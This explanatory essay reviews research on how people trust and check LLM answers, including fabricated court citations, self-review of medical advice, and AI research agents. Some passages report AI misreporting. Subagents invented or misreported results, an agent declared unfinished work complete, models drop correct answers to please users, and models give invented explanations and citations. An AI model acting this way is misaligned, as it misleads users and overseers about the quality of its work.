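Unlike a change in tone alone, an explanation gives the reader something to check, so in principle it should expose wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its explanations came from ChatGPT and its links from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on LLMs.

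| Theta's reply | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average over right and wrong answers.)

People followed bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the questions were ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. One asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The correct answer is no, because echidnas also lay eggs, but "yes" sounds right.

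Explanations made people more likely to follow an answer whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so decisions did not get worse overall, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically reliable. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically reliable.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the LLM's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. The links were also real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links might make people more trusting without giving them a way to find the error.

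The best format depends on how accurate the model is. If people kept following right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would make correct decisions most often with sources alone when the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and with an explanation and sources when it is right more often than that.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared types of explanation. They gave people with a high-school education eight hard science and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. They were assigned to five groups of 25, and the researchers measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

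| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's abstract describes reasoning and one-sided arguments as persuasive but uninformative, because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The figures support this only weakly. R1's full reasoning did not increase acceptance of wrong answers, and false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points between two groups could easily be chance. This applies to both the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers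 and the apparent harm from one-sided ones. The clearest difference is that people accepted more right answers when they saw R1's full reasoning or an argument for the answer.

People's sense of whether an explanation had helped them was a poor guide to how well they judged the AI's answers. Palod and colleagues asked after each problem whether the explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said it had for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of R1's actual reasoning. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A long attempt that confuses the reader may be a sign that the model had trouble with the problem, though the study did not test this.

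### Errors that readers miss

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still followed the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

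People do better when someone asks them to look for errors. In Park and colleagues' study, 69% reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it included an invented detail. Only 39% did so when it left out a necessary step, compared with 16% when the reasoning was intact. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they have to work out that a step is missing. Some may also have reasonably considered the missing step too obvious to state.

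People who read flawed reasoning without noticing the flaw rated their trust at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning, while those who noticed it rated theirs at 1.99. These ratings don't establish that noticing the flaw lowered trust, because people who already disagreed with the verdict may have searched harder for a mistake.

Expertise in communication does not seem to keep readers from being misled by fluent answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics from their own team evaluate answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat over three rounds. Some prompts were meant to trick the models. One asked about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, and Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible documents on related topics. The researchers report that evaluators confused criteria such as correctness and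 relevance, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because there were only three evaluators and the researchers changed both the questions and the evaluation forms between rounds. Tiredness, harder material or a different form could each explain why the evaluators' judgements drifted. The study's examples are more useful. They show how real references can surround an invented event, so that a reader who checks only that the links work would find nothing wrong.

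### Warmth, competence and human-likeness

An assistant's manner might also affect trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 participants, mostly students, talk to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each participant had 18 exchanges with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the other 57. Instructions in the prompt set each quality to a low, medium or high level.

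Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the average rating rose from the lowest level of each quality to the highest.

| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | no reliable change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | no reliable change | +0.49 |

Competence raised trust in a chatbot nearly four times as much as warmth did, even though it didn't make the chatbot seem more human. An emotional chatbot did seem more human, but people didn't trust it more. These results count against the idea that people trust a chatbot because it seems like a person.

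Nearly all the effect of warmth on trust came between the low and medium levels. Perhaps a cold chatbot put people off, and friendliness beyond ordinary politeness added little. Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether participants followed right or wrong advice, so the study can't show whether the added trust was a mistake. It is sensible to trust a more competent chatbot, but trusting a warmer one is sensible only if warmer chatbots also give better answers.

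These results concern how a chatbot behaves. Describing a chatbot in human terms, for instance as a companion that "understands" its users, changes what people expect before they start but doesn't change its replies. A user who has had 18 exchanges with the chatbot has better evidence than the description, so warm behaviour could have a large effect even if a warm description has a small one.

### Fluency on its own

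The argument that fluent language misleads people depends on evidence that good writing itself makes readers trust an answer more. None of these experiments isolated that effect, because none varied fluency alone. Steyvers and colleagues varied length, but a longer explanation also contains more reasons. Kim and colleagues added explanations, as did Palod and colleagues, and explanations bring new content. Kadambi and colleagues varied competence, which combined coherence, a part of fluency, with how capable the chatbot was.

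Park's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of fluency, because it changed the style and kept the reasoning the same. But it did this by swapping words like "definitely" and "perhaps", so it tested expressed confidence, and even the hedged versions were fluent.

A direct test would give people the same answers in polished and clumsy English, keeping the length, claims and expressions of confidence the same. Weizenbaum's unused plan to make ELIZA's replies gradually worse was an early version of this idea. The test would need both right and wrong answers. If clumsy English made people reject both equally, polish would raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If it made them reject mainly the wrong ones, perhaps because they read more slowly, polish would do more harm, since it would lead people to accept errors they would otherwise catch.

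The existing results make it plausible that fluency increases trust. Readers gave more credit to longer explanations that did not help them judge, and objected less when a few words sounded more certain. It would be surprising if they responded to length and confident wording but ignored good grammar. The low AUCs for readers' confidence also fit this argument, but they would fit equally well if the readers didn't know the subjects and could not have judged the answers however they were written.

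### Rejecting right answers

People in these experiments also rejected many correct answers. When right answers came without an explanation or sources, Kim and colleagues' participants rejected a third of Theta's, and Palod and colleagues' participants rejected 40% of R1's. This seems to be partly because people treat a bare answer as a warning sign. In Kim's study, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no explanation, and 29 because it gave no sources. But Theta's bare answers were right exactly as often as its others.

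Overruling a model did not make people more accurate in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were right on about half of all the questions, so people had some sense of when to object, but they didn't know enough to find a better answer.

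With more accurate models, underuse leads to more wrong decisions than overreliance does. Suppose Theta were right 90% of the time and people followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would make correct decisions 63% of the time when shown only its answers and 74% of the time when also shown explanations and sources, compared with 90% for someone who followed every answer.

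People would probably adjust to a model that was right nine times in ten, and the experiment's questions were unusually likely to make right answers look wrong. Following every answer is also unsafe when a single error could be serious. But with such a model, a warning that makes people more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong, would make most decisions worse. To improve decisions, the warning would have to appear much more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

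## Failures in use that follow from the differences

When an answer comes without a reliable warning that it may be wrong, people rely on what they would expect of a colleague. Four of those expectations don't hold for LLMs.

| Difference | Expectation that fails | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven ability | Whoever does the hard part well can do the rest | Over-delegation: the user hands over work the model can't do |
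| Steady confidence | Doubt shows in the wording | Fabrications that nobody checks |
| Invented reasons | A sensible explanation reports how the answer came about | False reassurance |
| Shared training | Two sources that agree are probably right | Shared errors that look like confirmation |

### Invented cases in court

In June 2025 a defence lawyer in a New York trademark dispute filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. In February 2026 Judge Failla explained how this happened in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. The lawyer testified that he had found cases through internet searches and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, one of them by a citation-checking program. He never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated reviews had introduced the errors, but Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the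 cases.

He apparently expected a false citation to look wrong, or one of the programs to flag it. But a fabricated citation has a case name, a volume and a page number like any other. After the court warned him, he filed another brief with a made-up case, whose volume and page number belonged to an appeal against a criminal conviction. The link between confidence and accuracy therefore failed first, since nothing in the text distinguished the 14 fakes from the rest. The AI reviews may then have falsely reassured him, although Failla doubted so much of his account that their effect is unclear.

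A co-defendant's lawyer told him about the fakes two days after he filed the brief. Failla eventually struck out his filings and entered judgment against his client. In October 2026, she also awarded the lawyer who had reported the fakes $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

Such cases are now common. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 court decisions about AI-invented content by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The figure comes from the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, which listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the software company Vaquill AI (2026). Charlotin points out that he tracks only decisions about fake citations, not all fake citations. The rise could therefore reflect more use of AI, more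 alert opponents or more judges writing about the problem, and the count does not show how often filings prepared with AI help contain a fake.

### Medical answers that pass their own review

Developers sometimes have a model review its own medical advice before a patient sees it, as a doctor might reread a prescription. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether such a review makes sense. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something specific, such as a valid example of a concept, and later to judge whether the result met the request. They also measured how often each model repeated errors that doctors had confirmed in LLMs' answers to realistic patient cases.

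The more self-consistent models also repeated more of the confirmed errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. A model that applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it reviews will approve its own mistake, so a passed review doesn't show that the answer is sound. The association is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of safety, though with only ten models it doesn't show that consistency causes errors.

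No patients took part, so the study can't show how many people would act on the errors. The experiments on reliance suggest that many would, since participants followed most of the wrong answers they saw, though the questions were about general knowledge, not their own health. A model's stated confidence would not have helped them much, judging by GPT-4o's nearly uniform confidence ratings on the Chinese nursing exam.

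### Two research papers

A clear case of over-delegation comes from AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent (an LLM that uses software and works unattended) the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One question was about the personas of LLMs, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and powerful computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

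The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the data question, the agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Its reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude that from a few failed attempts.

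A person who could do this much engineering would probably also know when an experiment was too small to settle a question. Twelve specialist collaborators who made forecasts beforehand did not expect the agents to have this judgment, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. But 9 of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

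The agents also stopped too early. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper again. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The agents did not hide the poor verdicts, and their completion reports listed what they would do with more time. But a manager who saw only the word "complete" would have expected better work. The chess web pages in Mineault and colleagues' test were a clearer example, because the models delivered working code with invalid puzzles.

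Subagents (helpers that the main agent gave part of the work) invented or misreported results five times, which is more worrying for a user. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five cases. Kirgis and colleagues found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented in the papers themselves.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders had spent months on their own approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. A run on the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed most of the same weaknesses, so those weaknesses were not specific to one model. Tests of newer models are planned, and those models may do better.

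### An exam and a spot check

An employer might try to prevent over-delegation by testing the model first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that required written answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. Its written answers scored 0.447 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answers, and no model scored above 0.451 on the written questions.

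These numbers are on different scales, so 0.447 doesn't mean that more than half of the written answers were wrong. In a sample of those answers, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct, and the others were the wrong ones or did not exist. This is firmer evidence of a problem. Models that answered the question more directly tended to score lower for correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46).

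The models ranked in almost the same order on multiple-choice questions as on written answers (0.94). A law firm could use such a multiple-choice test to choose a model, but not to decide how much of its work to check. Nobody gave the questions to lawyers, so we don't know whether a person's exam result would overstate the quality of their written work as much.

Random spot checks work for LLMs up to a point, because the math of random sampling is the same whether a person or an LLM made the errors. With 14 fakes among 60 citations, the chance that five random checks all miss is 25% (46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56). Ten checks would have had a 95% chance of including at least one fake. If only one citation had been fake, that chance would have been only 17%.

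A sample of correct citations is weaker evidence about the rest when they come from an LLM than when they come from a trainee. If a checker looks up ten of a trainee's 60 case citations and all are correct, the trainee evidently looks cases up, and the other 50 probably exist too. Ten correct citations from an LLM may show only that those cases are famous. Since models recall obscure facts less reliably, a checker learns more by picking the least familiar cases than by picking at random.

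### "Are you sure?" and "why?"

A conscientious person who is asked "Are you sure?" checks their notes. An LLM without tools can only answer again from the same parameters and a conversation that now contains a hint of disapproval. It may defend a wrong answer, or drop a correct one to agree with the user.

A more thorough form of self-criticism did better in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where each agent could send its draft to a reviewer that saw only the finished document. Over as many as 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which did not fix the faults, and they never restarted with a better design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools. Neither agent gave the reviewer a good paper,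 so it is possible that it would have rejected anything.

Asking people to explain a mistake can reveal that they didn't do the work. When Failla questioned the lawyer under oath about how the fake cases had got into his brief, his contradictory answers helped convince her that he hadn't verified the cases. An LLM would probably have given a coherent account of a search that never took place, just as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way. A coherent explanation is therefore much weaker evidence from a model than from a witness. Asking for one is still useful if the reply contains claims that the user can check, such as a page number.

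### A second opinion

A second opinion is most valuable when the two advisers make different mistakes. Suppose two models answer the same multiple-choice questions. Both are right on a share *r* of the questions and both are wrong on a share *w*. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer in a share *s* of cases. When the models agree, their answer is right with probability *r*/(*r* + *ws*).

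| Per 100 questions | Independent errors | They often miss the same questions | They also tend to choose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1.3 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 95% | 91% |

When the two models' errors are independent, the second model agrees with only 1.3 of the first model's 20 wrong answers, and its disagreement on the rest gives the user a reason to check them. In the last column, the second model agrees with 7.2 of the wrong answers.

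The overlap of 12 questions is invented, but researchers have measured how often models choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examines 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. The paper's regression suggests that buying from a different company helps little, since a shared developer raises agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Higher accuracy raises agreement more, to a predicted rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. That rate would lower the 91% in the table to 89%.

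Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as making the same error. Manrique and colleagues found that several of their hardest questions were unfair or flawed. Two referred to a document the models didn't have, and one offered an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Adding models to a vote helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ, the average vote of *n* models has the same variance as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent models. The errors in the last two columns of the table have a correlation of 0.5, at which fifteen models would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent models.

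Manrique and colleagues tested majority voting among 15 models. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, below Gemini's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which is slightly too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat all but four of them, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. The 87% also lacks a baseline. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

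LLMs rarely all give the same wrong answer, but it does happen. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer.

Shared errors can also harm people who never use an LLM. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same kind of job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was a mistake. But when one model underrates an applicant, other models are more likely to underrate them too.

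People share errors too, as the crowd that voted for Philadelphia did, but a human second opinion is often better than another chatbot's because it draws on different evidence. The co-defendant's lawyer was useful in the Flycatcher case because he compared the citations with law reports, which a chatbot without access to them could not have done.

### Checks that fit LLMs better

Users can check an LLM by asking it many versions of a question and by running much of its output through a search engine or a computer.

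| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Close variants | Answers that depend on an irrelevant detail | The same mistake in every version |
| Repeated sampling | Errors that vary from run to run | Errors that recur every time |
| Looking up sources | Invented or misquoted sources | Important sources that the answer omits |
| Running the code | Programs that fail a test | Working programs for the wrong task |
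| Displayed uncertainty | Errors on questions where the model's probabilities are spread out | Confident errors |

**Close variants.** Mancoridis and Hitzig asked models to edit a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then to answer the edited question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The samples were small, and a model may have failed by editing the question badly. But Manrique and colleagues also found that models tended to miss answers such as "none of the above" and choose a specific, plausible option instead. Variants can also reveal an influence that the model didn't state. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes in a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 no longer followed the principle it had just used to explain its choice. A user who tests a model with variants needs to know in advance whether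 each change should alter the answer.

**Repeated sampling.** Asking a model the same question several times works best when its wrong answers vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the disagreement alone showed that its answers were unreliable. If a model is right on 80% of runs for every question, the majority of three runs is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but if it always misses the same 20 questions in 100, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Repeated sampling also needs some randomness. At a temperature of zero, the setting Manrique and colleagues used, identical prompts will mostly return identical answers, even doubtful ones.

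Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Retrieval therefore doesn't replace opening the source, and confirming that the source exists isn't enough. The Flycatcher brief, for example, attributed quotations to eight real cases that did not contain them.

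Running code is a way to check it, just as opening a source is a way to check a citation. This may be why Kirgis and colleagues' agents did so much better at engineering than at research. When a machine crashes, it produces an error message, and the agent can try again until the message goes away. No error message appeared when an experiment used too little data to support its conclusion. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, which confirmed the numbers but didn't show that they answered the question.

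**Displayed uncertainty.** Models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study did. A product could pass on that information by marking doubtful answers or withholding them. The evidence that this would help readers comes from a simulation on short factual questions. Models' estimates are cruder for whole projects. The agents' reviewer usually rated their papers a "weak reject", which was right to be negative but too mild. A harsher rating might have prompted the agents to start again.

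### When an ordinary check is enough

The lawyer in the Flycatcher case could have prevented the failure without any of these newer methods, by looking up 60 citations and reading the cases, as lawyers had to do before LLMs existed. The strange origin of an error makes no difference when someone can check every item against an outside record. In her opinion, Failla does not object to using AI for research and writing, only to filing the results unread.

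Ordinary checks also catch many routine faults. A page count would have shown that the agents' papers were too long, and expert review was enough to reject them without any knowledge of how the model worked. Recalculating a total or testing a web page before publishing it will catch an LLM's mistake as readily as a colleague's.

Such checks become harder to sustain as the volume of text grows, because a model can write a brief faster than a person can read the cases. Courts have a further safeguard in the opposing lawyer, who has a strong reason to find mistakes, but this works only if that lawyer reads the cases. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers after finding that both were using AI to argue.
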